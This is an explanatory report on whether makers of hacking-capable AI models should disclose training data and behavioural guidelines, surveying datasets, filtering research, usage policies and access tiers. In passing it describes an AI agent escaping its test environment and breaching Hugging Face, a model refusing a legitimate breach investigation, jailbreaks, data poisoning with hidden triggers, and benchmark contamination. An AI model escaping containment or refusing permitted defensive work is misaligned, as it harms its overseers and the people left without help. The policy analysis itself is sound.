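# Should developers of AI models that can hack disclose their training data and behavioural guidelines?

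## What are developers being asked to disclose, and why does hacking ability matter?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now find weaknesses in computer systems and break into them. The companies that develop these models choose what a model learns from and which rules of conduct it learns to follow, and they decide how much of either to make public. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), three security researchers in Austria, ask model-makers to disclose both: "Be transparent on your ethical guidelines and training data."

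Happe and colleagues write about penetration testing, in which a security professional breaks into a system to find its flaws before a criminal does. They ask how the ethics of this work change when it is done by an AI agent, a model that plans and acts through software tools with little supervision. The sentence on transparency ends a short passage of advice to companies that train models. They generally prefer open weights, meaning that the developer releases the model's learned parameters for anyone to download and run, because defenders can then use and inspect the model. But they think models with offensive ability should stay closed and reach users only through structured access, an interface that the developer controls and monitors, with a thorough identity check on each customer. Whether the weights are open or closed, they want the developer to add safeguards and train the model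 with ethical guidelines. They concede that attackers can get round safeguards, but want them anyway because they make an attack harder.

The paper gives no argument for its sentence on transparency. It does not specify how much a developer should reveal, or whether the public, customers, regulators or other researchers should receive it. It is far more exact about what people who build hacking tools on top of a model must disclose. They must name the models they tested, down to the version, and publish a safety review that lists which actions the tool refuses by design and which it cannot reliably refuse because the underlying model is unpredictable.

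Other parts of the paper suggest a reason for the request. A tool inherits the flaws and opacity of the model it uses, and the tool's author cannot fully control what that model does. Happe and colleagues also hold users responsible for an agent's foreseeable actions on the assumption that the model contains no backdoor, but a user who knows nothing about the training data has little reason to assume that. However, when discussing whether toolmakers should publish their source code, Happe and colleagues warn that malicious users can study a tool's internals and remove its safeguards. They leave open whether the same concern weighs against disclosing a model's guidelines or training data.

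### How developers train a model, and where guidelines enter

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine its output, and training is the process of adjusting them. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, mostly web pages, books and program code, and has it predict each fragment from the text before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragments more likely. Public text includes software manuals, bug reports and write-ups of past break-ins, so a pre-trained model already contains a good deal of security knowledge. It is not yet much use as an assistant because it only continues text.

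Next the developer trains the model to imitate examples of good answers to requests. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The scores can come from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Hacking exercises suit automatic checks well because they have a clear result, such as whether the model obtained a protected file.

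Developers mostly train behavioural guidelines, a broader term for what Happe and colleagues call ethical guidelines, into a model after pre-training. Staff write example answers that follow the guidelines, and human or machine raters score the model's answers on how well they follow them. Some developers also train the model on the text of the guidelines. The trained model then tends, for instance, to help patch a flaw and to decline to write ransomware. Developers also add controls outside the model's weights, including instructions that precede every conversation and separate filters that block or flag dangerous requests. Published guidelines therefore describe how the developer intended the model to behave, and the finished model can behave differently.

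"Training data" covers web text and code, specialised collections, human ratings, practice tasks and text that other models wrote for training. A developer that described its web text but left out its practice tasks would satisfy one reading of the request, but for a model that can hack, it might have omitted the most important part.

### Dual use, open weights, jailbreaks and data poisoning

A tool or skill is dual use if it serves both defenders and attackers. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of remote desktop software, which a help desk can use to repair a computer from afar and an intruder can use to keep access to a victim's network. Hacking ability in a model is an especially clear case, because a flaw must be found before anyone can fix or exploit it. The gain to defenders is already large. Happe and colleagues cite figures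 from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, showing 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, accounted for 271 fixes in a single release.

Dual use also means that a refusal can hinder defenders. In July 2026 an agent from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of its test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Happe and colleagues recount that Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus model to investigate the breach. Opus refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so the company used an open-weight model instead.

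A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of its control over how the model is used. Anyone with adequate hardware can run the model privately and alter it, including by removing the refusals that the developer trained in. A developer can release weights while keeping the training data secret, or withhold the weights and describe the data, as Happe and colleagues recommend for models with offensive ability.

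An attacker can try to jailbreak a closed model with an input that gets it to do what its guidelines forbid. Developers' own abuse reports show that a model's protections sometimes fail. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material where a developer is likely to collect it for training, so that the trained model has a hidden fault, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Because jailbreaks target the guidelines and poisoning targets the data, the risk of publishing the guidelines does not reliably predict the risk of publishing the data.

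### How well current models hack

Disclosure is urgent mainly because models can hack well. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. In an earlier test, AISI had planted a weak route for models to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new network had stronger security controls and no such route, yet two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed.

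*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took five hours and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the test network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design. The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its simulated networks before.

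Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several limits of the test. No security team was watching and responding. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an intruder who had already broken in would. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can work their way through a hardened network from the inside, but it does not establish whether they could get in from outside or go unnoticed once there.

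AISI also ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, and its technical report on the test, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the results do not reflect performance in public use. This is probably the most important test condition for the disclosure question. The ability is in the weights whether the safeguards are on or off, but the model's trained refusals and the filters around it keep ordinary customers from using that ability. A disclosure of behavioural guidelines would describe the rules that those safeguards are supposed to enforce.

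AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of the company's risk scheme. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies for that tier if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy concerns the ability to carry out a whole attack. The evidence on finding unknown flaws in real products is more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none in the "elite" class. GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded on 14% of easy, 15% of medium and 17% of hard challenges.

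AISI's previous benchmark was a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of security task a leading model could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

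In tests during 2025, open-weight models trailed the best closed models on hacking by six to ten months. AISI has since measured a narrower gap, though it cautions that open models may not repeat the closed models' most recent jumps in ability. If they do, keeping a capable model closed delays the spread of its abilities by months, perhaps less.

### Security models and general models

Happe and colleagues address anyone "creating LLMs with offensive cybersecurity capabilities". A few companies build such models on purpose. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes alias2-mini, a small model that the firm designed to run on customers' own machines and tested on hardening networks against intruders. The leading models mostly gained their hacking ability without being designed for it. Claude Mythos Preview had no specific training for cybersecurity, according to Happe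 and colleagues. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy.

Disclosing training data could explain more about a specialised model's hacking ability than a general model's. The maker of a specialised model probably has a distinct collection of security material that it could name and describe. The maker of a general model might truthfully answer that it has no such collection, which would explain almost nothing about where the ability came from. An outsider also could not judge a claim that a model had no specific security training without some account of the tasks it practised on.

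The boundary between models built for security work and other models is not firm. OpenAI offers approved security professionals a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses less, as Thesis9 notes. The behaviour its developer permits makes this version a security product, and a description of the training data alone could miss that entirely. It seems more sensible to request disclosure for any security-capable model, meaning one that can find or exploit weaknesses well enough to matter, whatever its developer intended.

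### What attackers want and what they can do

Disclosure might affect misuse by changing what attackers want to do or what they are able to do, and these two effects call for different evidence. A criminal who reads that a model refuses certain requests and that its developer monitors accounts may decide that an attempt is not worth the trouble, though he is as capable as before. Someone who learns which practice tasks made a model good at exploiting flaws could try to train another model the same way, even if his intentions haven't changed.

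There is reason to expect that attackers' goals will change little. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The judgement concerns AI in general, not disclosure, but it suggests that deterring these actors will depend on raising their costs and lowering their chances of success. Happe and colleagues write that malicious hackers operate outside ethical norms, so voluntary codes do not apply to them. A developer's disclosure is not a code for hackers, though, and it could still make the developer more careful without changing what attackers want.

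The recent change has been in hacking ability. At the start of November, Alexander Martin of the security news site The Record reported that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in step with the number of flaws that AI was uncovering (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Intruders were using software designed for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). They exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

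Disclosure could also help defenders. If Hugging Face had known in advance what Opus would refuse, it could have had another model ready before the breach. A company worried about poisoning might want to know where the code in a model's training data came from before letting the model write any. But information that reaches both attackers and defenders does not necessarily help them equally. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a warning from the NCSC's Dave Chismon that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If he is right, a disclosure with the same technical value to both sides could still favour attackers for a while, because they would act on it sooner.

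## What would disclosing training data involve?

A developer could answer a request for its training data with a one-sentence description or several terabytes of files. How useful either would be depends partly on which stages of training it covers, because each stage uses security material in a different form.

### Security material at each stage

Most security material in pre-training data arrives without anyone choosing it. To build a security assistant, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (*RedSage*, 2026) searched FineWeb, a public collection of web text containing about 15 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. Their classifier, a small model that sorts documents by topic, marked about 89.8 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the collection, as cybersecurity text. At the security company Trend Micro, Yu, Chiang and colleagues (*Primus*, 2025) ran a different classifier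 over FineWeb and got 15.3 billion. A developer's figure for the security text in its web data would therefore mean little unless the developer also explained what it counted as security text.

Much of this text concerns known flaws. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each publicly known flaw a number and a short description, and many websites copy and discuss the entries. The web also has exploit code (programs that take advantage of a flaw), reports that analyse malware, and write-ups explaining how competitors solved hacking-contest puzzles.

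In mid-training, the developer trains the model on a smaller body of text chosen to strengthen it in one field. Suryanto and colleagues chose write-ups of penetration tests, guides to hacking techniques, manuals for security tools, and example payloads (the code or input an attacker delivers to a target). Yu and colleagues added intelligence that Trend Micro's experts had gathered from underground forums and from honeypots (decoy systems that record what intruders do to them). For *MiST* (2026), Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues at the company Dream drew on vulnerability records, catalogues of attack techniques, and small scripted tests that imitate those techniques.

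Developers then fine-tune the model on example conversations. In these projects, other AI models wrote most of the security examples. Suryanto and colleagues had models turn their chosen documents into 266,180 conversations, of which 38,870 teach offensive skills. For MiST, a model invented a character who would be interested in a document, such as a professional who plays the attacker in security exercises, and then wrote a conversation between that character and an expert.

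In reinforcement learning, the training data is a set of tasks and the program that scores each attempt. Ovadia and colleagues used mild tasks: naming the type of weakness behind a flaw, predicting its severity rating and classifying vulnerable code. A developer could also use practice networks, or "capture the flag" challenges in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model learns from its own attempts, so a list of documents would leave out this stage of training.

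The training stages also affect one another. When Ovadia and colleagues trained MiST and an ordinary model of the same size with the same reinforcement learning, MiST scored higher at every checkpoint. A developer that disclosed only its practice tasks would leave out part of why those tasks worked.

### Five levels of disclosure

The least detailed disclosure is a summary that names broad categories of data, such as public web text and code. Some laws now require a summary of some kind. A more informative disclosure lists each source with its size. A dataset card adds the history of the data. Ovadia and colleagues promise one for MiST that will cover where each source came from, when they collected it, which licences apply, how they transformed the text and what restrictions they know of. A developer can go further and publish pointers to the data, such as web addresses and the version numbers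 of code collections, or release the data itself.

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "open data" for the highest level of disclosure, where the developer publishes the data from all stages of training, including the environments for reinforcement learning. If another model generated some of the text, the developer publishes that text and explains how it was generated. A partial release can still count if it contains a large portion of the data.

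Zingg and colleagues accept lists of web addresses only if someone could use them to rebuild most of the data. They reject a list if the developer filtered the pages or removed duplicates and kept the resulting selection private. They consider even an acceptable list weaker than the data itself, because pages change or disappear and owners change their licences. For example, the books in RedPajama, a public training collection, are no longer available. An attacker who controls a listed page can also replace its contents with poisoned text.

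Releasing all training data increases a developer's legal risk, because anyone can then search the data for copyrighted or personal material. It is harder to prove that a developer used such material when the data is closed. According to Zingg and colleagues, legal uncertainty has already reduced the supply of open training data, and some otherwise open developers hold back data they have no right to redistribute.

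Zingg and colleagues surveyed current models and found no notable example that combined closed weights with open data. Developers would need to combine the two if they followed Happe and colleagues' advice on offensive models and also read "be transparent" in the most demanding way. The request may still be reasonable, but well-known developers have not set a precedent for it.

To see what each level would reveal, suppose a company sells Harrier, a model for penetration testers. The company started with another developer's open-weight model and trained it on 4 billion tokens of security web pages, 40,000 programs from a public exploit archive, 9,000 competition write-ups and 200,000 generated conversations. It then trained the model further by having it attempt 1,200 hacking challenges. Thirty of these challenges are also in the benchmark, or standard test, whose results the company advertises.

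| Level | What the company publishes | Did Harrier train on working exploits? | Did it train on its own test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General summary | "Public web text, code, security references and synthetic data" | No way to tell | No way to tell |
| Sources with amounts | Entries such as "exploit archive, 40,000 programs" and "practice challenges, 1,200" | Very probably, though some programs may not run | Possibly, but the amounts do not reveal an overlap |
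| Dataset card | Dates, licences and processing steps, with a note that staff compared the documents with the test but did not compare the challenges | Yes, if the card records that staff ran the programs | The reader learns that nobody checked the challenges |
| Pointers | The address and version of each archive and challenge | Anyone can fetch the programs and try them | Anyone can compare the challenges with the test and find the thirty |
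| The data | Every file, including the generated conversations | As with pointers, and a search can also find exploit code in the conversations | As with pointers, and a search can also find test answers in the conversations |

One honest line in a source list nearly answers the question about exploits, without giving anyone an exploit. The question about the test is harder and probably matters more to a buyer, or to an official judging how dangerous Harrier is, because training on the test can inflate the score. A source list is little help with this question. The reader needs either a very careful model card or enough detail to compare the training data with the test independently. No level of disclosure by the company covers the data behind the open-weight model it started from.

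### What makers of security models disclose

Makers of specialised security models often publish far more than a general summary. Ovadia and colleagues give sources and amounts for MiST, a pair of models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers began with 64.7 million tokens of source documents, including 156,834 vulnerability records. They then used an open-weight model from the Qwen family to rewrite these documents as lessons, paraphrases, questions with answers, and short analyses, which produced about 936 million tokens, some 14 times the original amount. Adding some general instruction data brought the mid-training set to 975.7 million tokens. The fine-tuning set had another 1.55 billion tokens, including 352 million from security conversations.

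Another model therefore wrote almost all the security text that MiST learned from at these stages, and the rewriting seems to have mattered. The smaller version of MiST did better on nearly all security benchmarks than a comparison model trained on about 2.4 billion tokens of unprocessed security text. This supports Zingg and colleagues' demand that developers explain how they generate text, because even a complete list of MiST's original sources would not account for its scores.

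Ovadia and colleagues also explain how they kept test material out of training. They deleted source records that appear in certain benchmarks, and later dropped any training example that shared a 13-word sequence with a test. The procedure removed about 3.78% of candidate examples. They acknowledge that it cannot catch paraphrased test questions, which matters because the project uses paraphrasing on such a large scale. They plan to release only what licences permit, and may put riskier material behind access controls.

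Trend Micro released its datasets for Primus. The core collection has 674,848 entries and 190.9 million tokens, and Yu and colleagues break it down into 559,054 entries on vulnerabilities, 7,301 on malware and smaller groups. They also took 2.57 billion tokens from FineWeb after removing duplicates. The breakdown of the core collection sorts intelligence from experts by subject, so a reader cannot tell how much of it came from criminal forums.

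Primus also provides a real case of training on a test. To teach one version of the model to reason, Yu and colleagues took questions from CTI-Bench, a benchmark on threat intelligence, had an OpenAI model solve them, and trained on the correct solutions. They disclosed this and scored that version on questions from a professional security exam instead of CTI-Bench. Without the disclosure, anyone who later tested that version on CTI-Bench could have mistaken its familiarity with the questions for skill in threat intelligence.

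A developer can explain in detail how it prepared its training data without saying much about what the data contains, as Cisco did with Foundation-Sec-8B. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes collecting over 4 tebibytes of raw material and reducing it to just under 25 gibibytes of clean text, or 5.1 billion tokens. It explains the filters and reports how well the main one worked, but its chapter on data gives no breakdown by source. Suryanto and colleagues list the dataset as closed.

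RedSage is the most open of the larger projects. Suryanto and colleagues used 11.7 billion tokens of web text and about 850 million tokens from selected sources, including 4,032 documents on offensive skills. They describe all their datasets as publicly available, but their ethics statement excludes copyrighted material from release unless the owners agree. The public version may therefore never include some of the tutorials and articles used to build the model.

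RedSage also has Harrier's problem, because it started from a Qwen model. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, trained that model on 36 trillion tokens, and Zingg and colleagues class the data of the Qwen 3 family as closed. The security data that Suryanto and colleagues describe amounts to less than 0.05% of that figure. On their own multiple-choice test of offensive skills, the Qwen model scored 88.2% before they trained it on this data and 88.7% afterwards. Answering such questions is very different from breaking into a network, but on this measure nearly all of the offensive knowledge came from data that Alibaba has not opened to outsiders. MiST also builds on Qwen models, while Primus and Foundation-Sec-8B build on Meta's Llama.

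A developer can avoid the problem by training from scratch, but that is expensive for anything except a very small model. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) presents a Spanish-language security model with 42 million parameters and a training collection of about 170 million tokens. The source list includes 87,998 vulnerability records and 139 documents from PayloadsAllTheThings, a public collection of attack inputs. The list is close to ideal, though the model is far too small to raise the concerns behind the request for disclosure.

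### What developers remove

Even a complete release of training data cannot show what the developer removed beforehand, sometimes by accident. Kassianik and colleagues found that common quality filters discarded some CVE pages and some pages from ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. Security writing is full of code, abbreviations and sentence fragments, so a filter can mistake it for something other than English. A developer of general-purpose models that used such filters could weaken its model's defensive knowledge without noticing.

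Developers can also remove data deliberately, for reasons other than safety. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, points out that a developer can filter data to suppress chosen information. A customer who sees only that a model lacks knowledge of a subject cannot tell whether the cause is a safeguard, censorship or a careless filter.

Some of the most detailed evidence that removing training data can work as a safeguard comes from biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained without text on dangerous biology would still lack that knowledge after someone tampered with its weights. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, the researchers compiled a list of telltale terms from 24,453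 biology documents and flagged any training document with at least two of them. The strictest version removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the pre-training set. A milder version ran flagged documents from the last part of training through a classifier, which allowed about half of them to stay. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on a version of the test that prevented them from comparing the possible answers, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for 10,000 steps on roughly 300 million tokens of text about the relevant biology. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as earlier safeguards,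 which developers add after pre-training.

The filtered models still used the answer when the researchers supplied a passage containing it. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of a dangerous subject, prevented this, but no defence the researchers tried withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and think the attacker's main difficulty may be finding good data.

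Later experiments have strengthened the general case for acting during pre-training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. It made learning about medicine 7,000 times less compute-efficient in their largest models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering and actively suppressed medical knowledge during pre-training. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi mention cyber misuse as a reason for their work, but like Rathi and Radford, they tested medicine.

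### Why hacking is harder to filter out

These results may well not carry over to hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small subset of documents, and that it fails on broad tendencies such as toxic language. Some security knowledge is precise, such as the details of a particular flaw. But AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A developer could delete every exploit from the training data and still have a model that reads code well, notices mistakes in it and keeps trying. Deleting the programming material too would make the model far less useful.

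Filtered models can still use text supplied to them, which also matters more for hacking. A hacking agent usually has tools, and if it can search the web, it can look up the vulnerability record that its developer removed from the training data. It may also have learned to hack through practice in reinforcement learning, which text filters don't affect.

Developers would also have to decide what to delete. The same vulnerability record can help a defender decide what to patch and an attacker decide what to try. Kassianik and colleagues found that a list of about 800 keywords wrongly flagged many documents as security text, though a trained classifier did much better. That classifier only had to separate security from other subjects. Separating offensive from defensive material would be much harder, and a filter strict enough to hinder attackers would probably also make the model less useful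 to defenders.

One alternative may be better for security. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes research on confining dual-use knowledge to a small part of the model's parameters during training, so that the developer can remove that part. The developer then has a model with the ability, for trusted users, and another without it.

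In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading companies had publicly mentioned removing harmful content before pre-training, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, how they did it or how they judged success. "Harmful content" might include exploit code, or it might mean only material about weapons and abuse, so such a statement is not evidence that a developer has reduced its model's hacking ability. Better evidence would be the results of the same hacking tests on two models, even small ones, one trained with the removed material and one without it.

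A developer can disclose that it removed text from its training data without publishing that text. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but, as a precaution, withheld the documents they had filtered out. A developer could similarly describe its security filter and report how much text the filter removed, without giving anyone a sorted archive of exploits. It might still want to keep the filter's exact rules private, because Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that attackers who know the rules can get poisoned text past the filter.

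## What would disclosing behavioural guidelines involve?

A description of training data helps explain what a model can do, but a customer also needs to know which requests the developer wants the model to refuse. Developers spread these behavioural guidelines over several documents, including public web pages and internal files.

| Document | What it contains | Whom it instructs | How public it is |
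|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Forbidden uses and penalties | Customers | Public at the leading US companies |
| Behaviour specification | How the model should handle requests and conflicts | The model and the staff who train it | Public at a few companies |
| List of blocked security activities | Kinds of security work that filters stop | Filters and customers | Public as categories with examples |
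| Access tiers | Who gets fewer restrictions, and for what work | Vetted customers and the staff who vet them | Public in outline |
| System prompt | Instructions that precede each conversation | The model | Public for some products |
| Grading rubric | How to score an answer during training | Human or machine raters | Mostly private |
| Detection rules | Warning signs, and the threshold at which a filter acts | Filters and the staff who review alerts | Private |

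### Usage policies

A usage policy sets conditions for the people and companies that use a model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids them from finding or exploiting weaknesses in a system without the owner's permission, creating malware, or developing tools for denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service until it fails. It exempts research, testing and tool development on systems the user owns or has permission to test, including bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic can warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user it suspects of breaking the rules.

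OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy has a similar test. OpenAI defines cyber abuse as "the compromise of the integrity, confidentiality, or availability of an information system". The definition includes dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorisation, or beyond what the owner authorised.

Both policies therefore depend on permission and intent, which a model usually cannot check. A tester hired by a company to break into its payroll server may type the same words as a thief. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI concedes that a model can rely only on what it observes in the conversation, which rarely reveals the user's full situation or intent. A usage policy sets out what both people may do, but not how the model should answer them.

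### Behaviour specifications

A behaviour specification describes how a developer wants its model to behave. OpenAI has published one, the Model Spec, since 2024. It ranks instructions from OpenAI, businesses that build on its models, and users, so that the higher-ranked instruction prevails in a conflict. Businesses and users can change defaults such as tone, but nobody outside OpenAI can override the hard rules. Short examples of good and bad answers show how OpenAI wants the model to apply a principle in difficult cases.

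The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes a red-line principle against using its models to create cyber weapons, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change on cybersecurity in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution has a short list of absolute prohibitions that includes clearly harmful cyber operations capable of substantial damage. These rules cover extreme cases, so a penetration tester who wants a small program to check for one known flaw would learn little from them.

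OpenAI intends the Model Spec mainly for human readers, including its own employees, users and policymakers. The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, which is usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave. OpenAI leaves out training recipes and some internal policy distinctions, so it may have detailed rules about exploits that do not appear in the Spec.

Many developers publish no behaviour specification. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested models from six developers but found only three documents that they considered behaviour specifications, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Google's was a 2022 list of 23 rules for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot that predates Gemini. The researchers found no specification for Meta or for the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

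### Blocked activities and access tiers

A list of blocked activities is more useful to a security team. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* listed two categories of blocked work. "Prohibited use" covered activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware or copying data out of a victim's network in bulk. "High risk dual use" covered work with legitimate defensive purposes, such as exploiting a flaw or building offensive tools. Filters blocked both by default, but security professionals could apply to the Cyber Verification Program for an exemption from the dual-use blocks.

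Since October that program has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes in detail. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis, and triaging and validating vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply, including bug bounty hunters and open-source maintainers, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing, offensive tools and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, and each can request access for up to 75 people. They must attest to background checks and strict controls on accounts and devices, and provide evidence of their work. For example, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least two certified testers and a recent report, client reference or statement of work.

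Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 people per organisation, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. All three tiers still forbid denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent, among other things.

It is hard to tell whether Anthropic still prohibits some tools. One example is command-and-control software, which sends orders to computers that an intruder has taken over and which professional red teams use to imitate intruders. In an approval email from September that Fintable (2026) posted, Anthropic said that command-and-control infrastructure, like ransomware, was a prohibited use and would stay blocked. Red Team Access now covers imitating attackers and developing offensive tools. Anthropic's list of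 activities forbidden in every tier does not mention command-and-control, but the list is not exhaustive, so the block may still apply.

OpenAI started its own scheme, now called Daybreak, in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). It added two tiers in August, according to its *Changelog*. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches, and individuals can apply. Daybreak Red is for advanced, authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research, and only organisations can apply.

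The answer also depends on the model. According to OpenAI, a Blue user gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but faces the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, which reduces refusals only for users with Red approval. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a separate approval on top of Red. Even approved users get the standard refusals unless they switch Daybreak on for the request.

These admission rules matter to more than the two companies' customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A disclosure that covered only what the model refuses would leave out the companies' role in that decision.

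### System prompts, grading rubrics and detection rules

A developer can change a system prompt without retraining the model. Anthropic has published the prompts for its chat apps since 2024, but its other products have their own. A copy of the code behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, appeared online as *source dump of claude code*. Anthropic did not release this copy, so its wording may be inaccurate or out of date. It includes an instruction to help with authorised testing and hacking competitions, and to refuse destructive techniques and mass targeting. The instruction treats command-and-control tools as dual use and requires a clear context of authorisation, such as a penetration-testing job. If the copy is genuine, both testers and impostors can learn from it what context to supply.

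Grading rubrics are closer than published rules to what training rewards. For a request to exploit a flaw, a rubric might give full marks for explaining how to patch it and none for a working attack. Two developers could publish identical rules and still produce different models if their raters scored borderline answers differently.

OpenAI has released Model Spec Evals, a small set of test scenarios that covers as much of the Spec as possible. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes having models grade Claude's answers against the Usage Policy, with human review. Both test how well a model follows the rules. Publishing these tests reveals something about how a developer interprets its rules, but not the rubrics it used in training.

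Under its detection rules, a filter may score each request by how likely it is to be harmful and block everything above a threshold. Suppose a legitimate tester's request scores 0.72. A threshold of 0.7 would block it, while a threshold of 0.8 would let it through along with more requests from attackers. Customers know that such filters exist but don't know the thresholds.

Anthropic has given governments a closer look, with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AISI getting access to several versions of the filters it uses to catch jailbreaks. Their testers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after release, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

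### One request under the published rules

Suppose an independent researcher wants a model to write a proof of concept, a short program that demonstrates a security flaw. The flaw is in web-server software, and the vendor patched it two months ago. She plans to run the program on her own test server to confirm that the patch works. Both companies' usage rules allow this because she owns the server and means no harm, but it is less certain that the model will write the program.

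| User's access | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| No special approval | Help with patching; filters may block exploit work | Help with code review and patching; probably no working exploit |
| Defense Access or Daybreak Blue | "Validation" is allowed, but exploit development appears only in the tier above | "Patch validation" is a listed use, but the newest models keep their standard safeguards |
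| Red Team Access or Daybreak Red | Exploit development is allowed if authorised | Fewer refusals for authorised work |

Anthropic's published text no longer provides an answer at the Defense Access tier, because her program would both validate a patch and be an exploit. Anthropic may mean that the model can run an existing proof of concept but not write a new one, or it may allow both on a server she owns. She cannot apply for Red Team Access as an individual, so she would have to try her request and see whether it is refused. A refusal might not tell her whether the work is allowed, because Anthropic warns that its filters sometimes block work that a tier permits.

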